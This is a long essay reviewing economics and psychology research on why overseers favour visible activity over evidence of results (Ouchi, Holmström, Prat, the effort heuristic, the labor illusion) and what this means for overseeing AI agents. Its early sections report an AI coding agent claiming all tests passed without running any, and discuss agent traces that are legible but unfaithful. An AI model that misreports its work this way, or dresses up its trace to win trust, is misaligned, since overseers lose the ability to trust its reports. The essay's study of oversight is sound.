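# Why overseers prefer visible activity to evidence of results, and what this means for overseeing AI

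## Activity, results and what it means to prefer one

People who supervise work can judge it by watching it being done or by examining the result. A common complaint is that supervisors rely on visible activity (hours, presence, steps completed) even when they could measure the result. Economists and organisation theorists have studied this for decades, mostly in the supervision of human workers. It now matters for AI too, because people give tasks to systems that work through many steps on their own and then display a record of those steps.

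*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks given to Magentic-UI, an AI system that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much four adults and a student would save over five visits to the Philadelphia Museum of Art in a year if they bought annual passes instead of daily tickets. The system answered $195, but the right answer was $265. It also produced the usual kind of record, with a plan, a description of each action, a closing summary and screenshots of web pages. Such a record can look orderly even when the total is wrong. In a similar task about the Seattle Aquarium, ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong total, most commonly because the system could not find the youth price and used an estimate. In such an attempt, every other step may be sensible and the arithmetic correct.

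Someone checking the $195 figure can read through the record for mistakes or redo the sum from the museum's price list. The two checks give different kinds of evidence, which need separate names.

### Terms

An agent, human or not, does a piece of work for an overseer, the person or body that judges it. Economists call the overseer the "principal". An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, though usage varies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and applied four tests instead of adding another definition. To qualify, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, use software tools to change things in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions, so a chatbot that only converses does not count.

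Activity evidence is what an overseer can see of the work in progress, such as presence, effort, steps, logs and displayed reasoning. Outcome evidence is what an overseer can learn about the result from a test, a measurement or an independent check of the finished work. In the museum case, the record of browsing is activity evidence, and the price list plus a fresh calculation is outcome evidence. The $195 figure is the result the overseer has to judge, so it is not evidence of either kind.

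An agent's statement about the outcome does not count as outcome evidence either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what AI coding agents reported with what they had done. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained searches through the test files and no command that ran a test. A reader who believed the report would have been relying on the agent's word.

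An AI agent's trace is the record it shows of its plan, reasoning and actions. The reasoning trace is the part in which the model writes out its intermediate thinking, in full or as a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three parts of a trace: the plan the agent states beforehand, the log of actions it executes, and the report it writes at the end. The model writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software records the log as the actions happen.

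A trace's legibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. Legibility is how easily an outsider can follow what the agent did, while faithfulness is how closely the trace matches what actually produced the answer or action. A trace can be very legible but unfaithful. A faithful trace can also lead to a wrong answer, for example when it accurately records a bad estimate.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how often the system is right. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, factories and control rooms, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* in 2004. They treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it, and they call trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes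 a testbed for measuring calibration while people use an AI system, writes this as a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

Here H is an estimate of the person's trust at a given moment and M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If Δ is within a chosen threshold of zero, the person is well calibrated. Beyond that threshold, a positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust. Designers can set a tighter threshold where the risks are higher. As *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes, experimenters typically simply change how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it, so their data tend not to separate trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour.

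Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A single instance does not prove that a person's trust is poorly calibrated. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a person who accepts all 100 answers will accept two wrong ones, but may still be relying on the system about as much as its accuracy justifies.

### Ouchi's four cases

Whether an overseer should look at activity or results depends partly on which of them is informative. The standard treatment is *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), by the management scholar William Ouchi.

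Ouchi began with a puzzle from the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, with 22 employees. The warehouses that stored and shipped the same items needed about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. The buyers could put each part out to competing bids and rely on the price, so they didn't need to examine how a supplier made it. The warehouse foremen had no such price to rely on, so they watched the pickers and packers through the day, asked questions, gave orders, and checked a record of each worker's output in the evening. Watching workers is expensive, and the firm did it where it had no cheaper way to find out what it needed to know.

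In Ouchi's account, an organisation can observe its employees' behaviour or the results of that behaviour, and two conditions decide which is useful. The first is how well the overseer understands the way the work produces the result, which Ouchi calls knowledge of the "transformation process". The second is how well the overseer can measure the result. Combining these conditions gives four cases.

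| | Overseer understands how the work produces the result | Overseer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is measurable** | Apollo moon programme: watch behaviour or measure output | Women's fashion boutique: measure output |
| **Result is hard to measure** | Tin-can plant: watch behaviour | Research laboratory: ritual and "clan" control |

In the tin-can plant, managers know exactly which operations turn sheet metal into cans. Ouchi therefore assigns the plant to behaviour control, in which managers write down the rules and have someone watch the work. This choice is a little odd, since cans are easy to inspect. But he argues that if the workers and machines all perform the operations correctly, the cans must be good, so inspecting them would add nothing.

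Ouchi assigns output control to the boutique, where the reverse is true. Nobody can write down what makes a successful fashion buyer, so a supervisor watching the buyers work would not know what to look for. But the accounts clearly show the results: how far the shop had to mark down each buyer's leftover dresses, how fast the stock turned over, the sales volume and the profit margin.

The Apollo programme can be overseen by monitoring behaviour or by measuring results. Engineers can specify every step needed to put a crewed capsule on the moon and bring it home, and success is easy to measure because the capsule either returns or does not. Ouchi's general rule for such cases is to use the cheaper method. Here a single failure would be disastrous, and measuring the result would reveal it too late to save the crew, so the programme monitors behaviour, with hundreds of ground controllers following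 each step.

In a laboratory, managers cannot state rules that lead to a discovery, and the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to become clear, so rewarding some scientists over others on early results would be risky. Ouchi thinks the organisation can only select people carefully and rely on the values they acquired in training, which it keeps alive through ceremonies such as seminars, society meetings and journal articles. He calls this clan control. It works through shared commitment, and it needs a stable membership because people acquire values slowly.

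The four cases are illustrations, and Ouchi offers no data on how often real managers follow the scheme. The scheme sets out when each kind of control makes sense, but not why people choose it. It has lasted nevertheless. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) still takes behaviour, outcome, clan and self control as the established categories for governing information systems, and argues that AI agents complicate them. Ouchi also warns that where neither behaviour nor output can be measured reliably, a control system built on measurements will tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

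### Three claims

If Ouchi is right, the supervisor in the can plant and the controllers in Houston have good reason to watch the work. Evidence of activity may be easier to gather than evidence of outcomes, arrive sooner, or be a better guide to quality when luck strongly affects the result. To call a preference for it a bias, one has to show that the overseer gives this evidence more weight than it deserves. The complaint that overseers prefer activity to results conflates three claims that need different kinds of proof.

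One claim is that overseers choose evidence of activity when they could have evidence of results. To establish this, a researcher needs a setting where overseers have a usable measure of results and pass it over. This condition is hard to meet because the measure must come in time to act on, take no more money or effort than watching does, and cover what the overseer cares about. A sales manager who has sound monthly figures for every employee but still ranks employees by hours at their desks would be an example, while mission control would not. Even the sales manager may have a reason, such as wanting to know who needs training, so observing the choice doesn't establish the motive.

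Another is about overweighting, where the overseer has both kinds of evidence but gives activity evidence more weight than its information about the quality of the work justifies. This is visibility bias in the proper sense. An experiment can detect it by keeping the finished work and the outcome evidence the same while varying a visible feature that has no bearing on quality, such as the length of a trace. If people rate the work higher when the trace is longer, they have overweighted it. When the feature does carry information about quality, as effort often does, some shift in judgement is justified, so the researcher needs a benchmark for how large it should be. A standard formula for combining two imperfect signals can provide one.

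Much suggestive evidence does not meet this test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people who accepted a wrong answer from an AI agent often justified it by pointing to a "reasonable" process. Activity evidence plainly contributed to this overreliance. But a person who reads the trace and never looks up the prices has no outcome evidence to underweight. The fault might lie in the decision not to check, which belongs under choosing, or there might be no fault, if checking would have been a greater burden than the error.

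The remaining claim is that organisations and developers design their oversight systems around activity. Supporting it would take an inventory of what these systems record, display and require, compared with what they could feasibly show about results. The AI Agent Index provides part of this evidence. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 10 of the 30 products in the index gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. The developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

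This contrast is between unlike things, because safety results concern a product in general and a trace concerns one piece of work. The index did not count how many products help a user check a particular answer. It also relied on public information, which for many products sold to businesses did not show whether anyone could monitor individual runs. The figures show that readable records of activity are common, but not that developers chose them over checks on results.

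An organisation can also have a design of this kind without anyone in it being biased. *Redrawing the AI Map* gives the example of auditing, where a conclusion without supporting documents has no value, even if it is correct. An audit firm that insists on records of the work is therefore meeting a requirement of its trade. Conversely, a manager may overweight visible effort even in a system that measures results very well. Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore only weak evidence for the others.

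### Why the question arises for AI agents

AI agents produce a lot of evidence of activity. In the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the agents executed a median of 59 actions per session, and many also wrote plans and commentary in ordinary prose as they worked. Human workers leave no comparable record. Visible effort also takes up a person's time, while a model can generate a page of orderly explanation with very little compute.

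Evidence of results has not become as easy to get. Repeating the museum sum takes a few minutes, and a good set of tests can partly check a program. But an overseer who wants to verify that an agent has found every relevant source for a report, or that a large change to a program has no hidden fault, may have to redo much of the work, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. Reading or glancing at the trace is easier because it is already on the screen, and under Ouchi's rule of taking the cheaper method, it will sometimes be the right choice.

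But his rule assumes that the overseer can see the behaviour. The foreman in the parts warehouse watched the packers work, whereas the overseer of an AI agent reads a trace, part of which the agent wrote about itself. The part it did not write, the log, is usually far longer than the closing report. In those coding sessions, the logs had a median of 59 actions, compared with four claims in the report.

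## The view that watching the work is often the better choice

Ouchi's rule of taking the cheaper method assumes that a measured result is a good guide to the work behind it. Economists who study delegation have concentrated on cases where it is not. Results depend on luck as well as the agent's effort, often arrive too late to act on, and may capture only part of what the overseer wants. An overseer who judges by results alone will reward some agents for good luck, penalise others for bad luck, and push all of them towards whatever is measured. Watching the work can correct these errors, and the economists' theory specifies fairly precisely when it does.

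### Separating effort from luck

In the basic model, an agent chooses how much effort to make, the overseer cannot see the choice, and a result follows:

x = e + ε

Here x is the result, e is the effort, and ε is everything outside the agent's control, such as market conditions or errors in the measurement. An overseer who pays by results makes the agent's income depend on ε as well as on e. The model assumes that agents dislike this risk, so they want higher pay for bearing it. The economist Bengt Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel prize lecture, gives a formula for the best share of the result to pay the agent in a simple version of the model:

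α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the result, and c″ is how steeply the burden of extra effort rises. If r and c″ are both 1, the justified payment to the agent is half of each extra unit of value when the variance is 1, but only a tenth when it is 9. An overseer who has only noisy results to judge by can therefore offer only a weak incentive.

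Other evidence may help, such as a supervisor's impression of how the agent works. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an additional signal y allows a better contract than the result x alone. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that y has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x already carries. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

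f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action a appears only in the part that contains x alone, so anyone who knows x can learn nothing more about a from y. In all other cases, some contract that uses both signals makes both parties better off, however noisy y is. Holmström concluded that "even the most casual supervision" has some value.

Suppose a home insurance customer's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the customer's precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. As Holmström explains in the lecture, the insurer should therefore make the customer bear a fixed amount of any loss, as an incentive to take care, and pay the rest, however large.

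A signal can also be useful because it shows how luck affected the result. In an example from the 1979 paper, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine may fail because of a component he doesn't control. If the overseer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more when the failure was outside his control.

Results can also come too late to guide a decision. Holmström argues that pay should depend on late information once it arrives, and he suspects that companies still let executives cash in their share awards too early. But deferred pay doesn't help an overseer who has to decide this week whether to correct an agent, or whether to let the next stage of a project go ahead. Activity may be the only evidence available until the result comes in.

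*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites a textbook that counts the principle among the few general results in its field. But the principle makes watching easy to justify, because it assumes that a signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it does not show how much the signal is worth. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring when the agent is indifferent to risk, or when everyone can tell afterwards exactly how the action led to the payoff. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from a more precise signal shrink towards zero as the agency problem weakens. Holmström himself pointed to cheaper arrangements, such as looking into the agent's conduct only after a bad result, or at random.

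Unless the overseer can see the action perfectly, the principle supports including in the contract any result that carries further information about the action, too. The principle also concerns what the agent did, which is not always what the overseer wants to know. Someone checking the museum total wants to know whether $265 or $195 is right, and the agent's conduct is only indirect evidence of that.

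### When the measure covers part of the job

Rewarding a result can be a mistake even when the result doesn't depend on luck and is available immediately. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

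Holmström and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right. In the version Holmström gives in his lecture, a salesperson divides time between selling, which the firm can measure perfectly, and protecting the firm's reputation, which it can measure only through patchy customer feedback. If time spent on reputation reduces time spent selling, a higher commission means the salesperson gives up more money by looking after the reputation. The firm can respond by paying for good feedback, however unreliable, or by cutting the commission. The best commission is zero if reputation is essential, the firm cannot measure it at all, and the salesperson divides a single pool of time between the two tasks. The salesperson then has no reason to favour either task, and will still do some work as long as complete idleness is unpleasant.

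This result gives a possible answer to the complaint that overseers ignore good measures of results. A manager who has accurate sales figures but chooses not to base rewards on them may understand the job better than the critic does.

Holmström illustrates the danger with Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily and set them ever tighter sales goals. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million in profit from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 public schools.

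Scandals are a selected sample, but there is also experimental evidence. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* describes a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, in which a bonus for each item increased quantity at the expense of quality. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) found that paying by the piece also increased quantity in a data-entry business, and that enough monitoring could improve quality, which the piece count did not measure.

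A firm that gives up strong rewards for results needs another way to direct effort, and Holmström thinks this explains many rules that look like a fixation on presence. His example is a task that an employee can do equally well at home or in the office, but at home the employee can also spend time on children, sport and television. An employee who kept the full value of the output would weigh these against the work correctly, so the firm could leave the choice to them. An employee on a fixed wage or a small commission will give the work too little time. Requiring attendance at the office removes some of the alternatives and so partly replaces the missing incentive. Holmström and Milgrom therefore predict that people who work from home will earn more of their income from performance pay.

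### Paying for behaviour or for outcomes

In *Agency Theory*, the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) turned this theory into propositions about when firms pay for behaviour and when they pay for outcomes. She describes the choice as a trade-off between the cost of measuring behaviour and the combined cost of measuring outcomes and shifting risk to the agent. Ouchi's scheme leaves out risk and treats what an overseer can observe as fixed by the task, whereas Eisenhardt argues that an overseer can buy more information about behaviour through budgets, reporting procedures or another layer of management.

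Paying for behaviour makes more sense when the overseer already has good information about it, when outcomes are very uncertain, or when the agent is especially averse to risk. It also makes more sense when someone can specify the right steps in advance, which Eisenhardt calls programmability. She expects a shop cashier to earn an hourly wage and the founder of a technology company to hold shares in it. Paying for outcomes becomes more attractive when the overseer wants to pass risk to the agent, or when their goals conflict sharply. An agent who shares the overseer's goals will do the right thing unobserved, so there is little reason to make that agent bear risk.

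Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, had tested part of this on the pay of salespeople in 54 shops. Programmability was strongly related to how a shop paid its staff. The amount of behaviour it measured, the cost of measuring outcomes and the uncertainty of the business also mattered. This supports the view that firms choose controls in response to information and risk, and do not simply favour one kind. But Eisenhardt counts an ordinary salary as payment for behaviour, and a shop can pay salaries without anyone watching the staff closely, so the study is weaker evidence about how managers weigh what they see.

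### How much weight activity deserves

For that question a simple benchmark from statistics is more useful. Suppose an overseer wants to estimate the quality of a piece of work and has two readings of it, one from activity and one from the outcome. Each reading equals the true quality plus an error. Neither is too high or too low on average, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of its error. For activity, the weight is:

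w(activity) = (1/σ²(activity)) / (1/σ²(activity) + 1/σ²(outcome))

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for activity and 4 for the outcome. The variances are then 4 and 16, and weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the activity looks like work worth 80 points and the outcome looks like 60, the best estimate is 76. The overseer is right to stay close to the activity reading, though an onlooker might accuse them of caring about appearances and ignoring a poor result.

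Now suppose the agent learns to make its activity look more productive than it is, for instance by staying late with little to do or by writing tidier reports. The standard deviation for activity rises to 8, so its variance rises to 64. The weights swap, to 0.2 for activity and 0.8 for the outcome, and the same two readings give an estimate of 64.

Visibility bias can be measured as the amount by which an overseer's weight on activity exceeds the weight given by the formula. A weight of 0.8 is correct in one of these situations and four times too high in the other, and nobody can tell which without knowing how reliable the two readings are. If the overseer keeps the old weights after the agent has learned to make its work look better than it is, the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 6.4. The overseer would do better to ignore activity and use the outcome alone, which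 would give 4, and better still to use the correct weights, which would give about 3.6.

Dressing up usually makes work look better than it is, so the activity reading stays unbiased only if the overseer knows the average exaggeration and subtracts it. The larger standard deviation then represents how much agents differ in their exaggeration. An overseer who doesn't subtract the average will overrate the work even with the right weights.

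The errors in the two readings may also be related. For example, the outcome reading may be a rating from a customer who saw only the same signs of activity as the overseer and made some additional mistakes in judging them. Under the informativeness principle, which also applies to measures of results, this rating deserves no weight because it adds no new information. If the errors have standard deviations of 2 for activity and 4 for the outcome, this happens when their correlation is 0.5.

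### Two experiments on watching workers

The formula concerns how well an overseer can judge finished work. Watching may also improve the work. Two field experiments found that it did, though both leave some doubt about how much of the gain came from the watching.

Jackson and Schneider (2015), in *Checklists and Worker Behavior*, analysed an experiment in which a car repair firm gave its mechanics checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher during the experiment, and the mechanics used the checklists only when the firm directly monitored them. To get the same effect through pay, the firm would have needed to raise the mechanics' commission by 1.6 percentage points, or 10%. These figures imply that the mechanics already earned a commission of about 16%, so checking their behaviour produced a revenue gain that payment by results had not.

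Jackson and Schneider think the checklist both reminded mechanics what to look at and served as a way of monitoring them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 20% increase in revenue came from each. Revenue is also the firm's measure of success. A more thorough inspection may find more faults that need repair, but higher revenue alone does not show that customers got better value.

In later experiments with checklists at a car repair firm, described in *Promoting Best Practices in a Multitask Workplace*, Schneider found that weak incentives to use the checklists did much better than strong ones, because strong incentives took time away from repairs. The multitask argument thus applies to activity as well, since completed checklists are easy to count and mechanics will put them ahead of repairs if the firm pays enough for them.

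*Money or Monitoring* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes a monitoring test that used no memory aid, at a Chinese maker of electric cars. The researchers chose 79 production-line workstations, each with at least one new hire, and randomly assigned about 40% of them to extra monitoring. Plant staff already visited each station about 11 times a week, for around five minutes each time. For six weeks, the selected stations were supposed to get one more visit a week, but they got about 0.76. During each extra visit, a monitor filled in a form rating every worker present on production, safety, quality, attitude and overall performance.

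This small change raised the monthly scores that team managers gave workers by 3.11 points, compared with an average score of 81.3 at the other stations. The gains appeared in quality and safety, though the evidence for each separately was weaker. Production and hours worked did not change significantly. The monitored workers were also 12.5% less likely to be at the firm at the end of the year.

In a parallel experiment, the firm gave some new hires a one-off bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay, regardless of performance. Some heard about it with the job offer, and others received it as a surprise a month after starting. Those who knew in advance worked roughly 16 to 20 more hours a month, and those who were surprised worked about 30 to 33 more, but the scores their managers gave them did not improve. Both bonuses brought in more than they cost, but the extra monitoring did not,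 mainly because the firm had to recruit and train replacements for the people who left.

The experiment is good evidence that a little more watching can change how managers rate workers, but it is less clear that the cars got better. The team managers also kept the weekly count of visits to each station, so they could see which workers were getting more attention, and this may have influenced their scores. The monitored workers also received slightly higher performance bonuses, but the plants base these partly on what monitors record, and an extra visit is another chance to record something good. On the other hand, the quality score reflects failed tests and problems found during visits, and closer watching would normally uncover more problems. According to the paper, the firm finds individual performance hard to measure, which is a large part of the case for watching.

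### When watching makes decisions worse

Car workers and mechanics mostly follow procedures that their employers understand. Other agents are valuable because they know something that the overseer doesn't, and watching them can lead them to ignore what they know. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat showed how this happens even when everyone behaves rationally.

In Holmström's 1979 model, more information never hurts the overseer, because the parties can write a contract that makes the best use of it. Prat considers an overseer who cannot tie pay to what they observe, and an agent who wants only to be thought good at reading the situation, as someone hoping to keep a job would. The agent is either good or bad at this, and neither party knows which. The situation has two possible states, and the agent receives a private, imperfect signal about which one holds.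 The agent then picks one of two actions, and succeeds if the action matches the state. Neither action takes any effort, so laziness plays no part. The overseer wants success now and also wants to learn whether the agent is worth keeping. The overseer always sees whether the agent succeeded, and decides beforehand whether to see the action as well.

Prat's numerical example fits a fund manager choosing between technology shares and bonds. Each is equally likely to do better, and half of all managers are good. A bad manager's research is no better than a coin toss. A good manager's research always points to technology when technology is about to do better, but is no better than a coin toss when bonds are about to do better.

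Suppose first that investors see only whether the manager chose correctly. Averaged over good and bad managers, the research is right three times in four when technology is about to do better and half the time when bonds are. A manager who follows the research therefore succeeds with probability (3/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 5/8. Success raises the investors' belief that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. (The March 2005 version of the paper prints 2/5 for failure, but its assumptions give 1/3. The argument holds either way.) The manager therefore wants to succeed, and following the research gives the best chance of success.

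Now let investors see the holdings too. If they expect managers to follow their research, they will put these probabilities on the manager being good:

| | Technology does better | Bonds do better |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager held technology** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Manager held bonds** | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager who holds bonds during a technology boom gets a reputation of zero, because a good manager never misses one. When a manager's research points to bonds, it is right with probability 2/3. Holding bonds then gives an expected reputation of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3, while holding technology gives (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. The manager therefore buys technology despite the research, because holding bonds looks like the choice of a bad manager.

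Managers whose research favors technology buy it as well, so every fund holds the same thing. The funds then succeed half the time, and the investors' expected payoff falls from 5/8 to 1/2. Investors also can no longer find out which managers are good. Prat proves that letting managers choose partly at random does not solve either problem.

The harm arises only when one action is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If good managers could also recognise a good time for bonds, and were wrong about it no more than a quarter of the time, they would follow their research even when investors could see their holdings. Seeing the holdings would then help investors tell good managers from bad without doing any harm. The argument also leaves out effort, so it doesn't weaken the case for checking whether mechanics complete an inspection. It applies to work like that of Ouchi's fashion buyers,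 who are hired for their judgement.

Conformity of this kind is worst when results are hard to see. A manager is more tempted to buy fashionable shares if investors rarely find out when those shares do badly. Prat shows that the more often the overseer observes consequences, the more often they can safely observe actions too. He gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. He also notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, keeps working papers closed until the government has carried out the decision. This counts against the argument from delay, because late results make activity the only evidence available but also make the agent more tempted to choose whatever looks good.

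An overseer who accepts all this will still find it hard not to look, because once the agent has acted, seeing the action can only help the overseer judge the agent's ability. Not looking helps earlier, when the agent is deciding what to do, and only if the agent believes that the overseer won't look.

Prat cites as evidence a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which suggested that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely. Mutual fund investors typically looked only at yearly returns, while pension fund investors also had managers explain their strategies. The result fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of watching.

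An overseer can also lose by observing consequences when some mistakes do more harm than others, as *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) found. In Prat's model, all mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose a safety adviser knows that a plant has a serious fault one time in twenty, and that missing one does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. An adviser who wants a reputation for being right will lean towards reporting that the plant is safe, and will usually be right, but the overseer would prefer more false alarms if that meant fewer missed faults.

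Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one state is much more likely than the other at the outset, the overseer should see either the action or its consequences, but never both. Under Holmström's principle, however, the overseer should use every informative signal. The results differ because Holmström's overseer can set by contract how each signal will affect pay, while an overseer who can only form an opinion of the agent cannot stop the agent from acting to influence that opinion.

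## The view that visible effort distorts judgement

Economic models of delegation generally assume that an overseer who sees the work weighs it correctly. Psychologists have tested this assumption by showing people the same piece of work with different accounts of how someone made it. People have often rated the work higher when the account mentions longer hours or closer supervision. However, one of the best-known results has been hard to replicate, and in some settings the effect disappears or reverses.

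### Beliefs about how the work was made

Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford, wanted to explain why managers resist delegating even when it is beneficial. With Robert Cialdini, Benjamin Hanna and Kathleen Knopoff, he recruited 282 MBA students for an exercise in designing a wristwatch advertisement. Barbara Buell (1997) explained in a Stanford article that the students thought some of them would be managers and others subordinates, but all played managers. Some had more involvement and control than others, and all then judged the same finished advertisement.

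The 1998 study distinguishes two effects. Faith in supervision is the tendency to see work done under a supervisor's control as better than identical work done with less supervision. Self-enhancement is the tendency of managers to rate a product more highly the more they had to do with making it. Either effect may explain why a manager who supervised closely rates the work highly. But people who took no part in the exercise also rated the advertisement more highly when they believed it had received more supervision, even though they had not worked on it themselves. Among the managers, greater personal involvement raised the ratings further and improved their opinion of the subordinate and of their own ability to manage.

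Both effects shrank when the researchers wrote of a "team leader" and "team members" instead of a supervisor and subordinates. Changing the titles did not change the advertisement, so part of its apparent quality must have come from the students' ideas about supervision. It is uncertain how far this applies to real managers, because the students were playing a role and the quality of an advertisement is partly a matter of taste until there are sales figures.

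A smaller experiment, in *Work More, Then Feel More*, shows self-enhancement without any supervision. Its 35 participants each wrote an advertising slogan, and some had to put in more effort than others. Those who worked harder rated their own slogans 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 in the low-effort group. But 24 independent judges rated the two sets almost equally, at 2.54 and 2.48, a difference that chance could easily produce.

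Other people's effort can also influence a rating. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed that people use the effort behind an object as a shortcut for judging its quality, especially when quality is hard to assess. In their first experiment, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who were told 18 hours rated it higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

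The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half of the participants heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Each group tended to prefer the painting it believed had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours no less than everyone else. In the third experiment, participants judged pictures of medieval arms and armour. They rated the final piece more highly if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred.

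Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. Among people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the result for the paintings held up but the result for the poem did not. A revised poem experiment, on the recruitment site Prolific, gave mixed results. FORRT, an academic network that keeps an atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2004 study and classes the outcome as mixed. The atlas therefore has no replication of the armour experiment, the one that tested whether people rely more on effort when quality is harder to see.

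The design may explain why the paintings gave stronger results. Each participant saw two paintings and the hours spent on each, so the contrast was obvious. A reader of the poem saw only one figure and had to know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. If this explanation is right, visible effort should matter most when an overseer compares people side by side, as in annual appraisals. But a participant who sees 4 hours next to 26 can also guess what the researchers are looking for, and may answer accordingly.

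### Watching a search in progress

Participants in these experiments were only told about the effort. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) showed people what looked like effort. They built a copy of a travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same flight. Some got results immediately, and others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar. The other half also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and an animation of the fares it had found. The search was simulated, and everyone received the same list of flights and prices.

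Participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale, about the service's quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. Their answers averaged 5.36 with the display and 4.96 without it, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, but the display raised them by about the same amount at every length of wait. The display therefore made up for a delay that customers disliked. Readers might take a poet's 18 hours as a sign of careful work, but these customers did not see the delay itself that way.

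In the second experiment, the display could even lead people to prefer a slower service. Each of 118 people used two competing sites that returned the same itineraries at the same prices, one at once and the other after 30 or 60 seconds, and then chose between them. When the slower site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

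One innocent explanation is that customers learn from the display how much work the site is doing. Buell and Norton tested this on 143 people. Before a 30-second wait, they told some of them that the site was about to search 100 other sites, and listed the names. These people then saw an ordinary progress bar while they waited.

| What participants saw | Sites they thought the service had searched | Rated value (out of 7) |
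|---|---|---|
| Progress bar only | 21 | 3.82 |
| List of sites, then progress bar | 53 | 4.49 |
| Running display of the search | 28 | 5.13 |

The list was much better at persuading people that the service had searched widely, but the display produced the higher rating. The list still raised the rating above the bare progress bar's, so information probably accounts for some of the effect. People reported about as much unease with the display as with the bar, so the display wasn't simply calming them.

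A fourth experiment, with 116 people, directly varied how much work the service appeared to do. The service searched either 3 sites and returned 15 results, or 36 sites and returned 433, but the best flight was the same in both cases. Showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89. The number of sites had no significant effect on ratings, although people had noticed it. Showing the search appeared to help more when the service searched 36 sites, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

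The third and fourth experiments share a weakness. Buell and Norton excluded people who made extreme guesses about the number of sites, 17 from one experiment and 16 from the other. Since the display can affect those guesses, these exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The first two experiments don't have this problem.

In the fifth experiment, displaying effort lowered people's ratings of a service when they could see that the result was poor. In a laboratory, 280 people used a dating site called "Perfect Match", which gave everyone the same profile and a compatibility score of 96.4%. Only the photograph varied, and other people had already rated the photographs for attractiveness. When the photograph was attractive, people rated the service 4.06 after a 15-second wait with a display of the search, compared with 3.34 for an instant answer, though this difference fell short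 of the usual standard of significance. When it was unattractive, they rated the service 2.47 after the same wait and display, and 2.10 after 30 seconds, compared with 3.24 for an instant answer.

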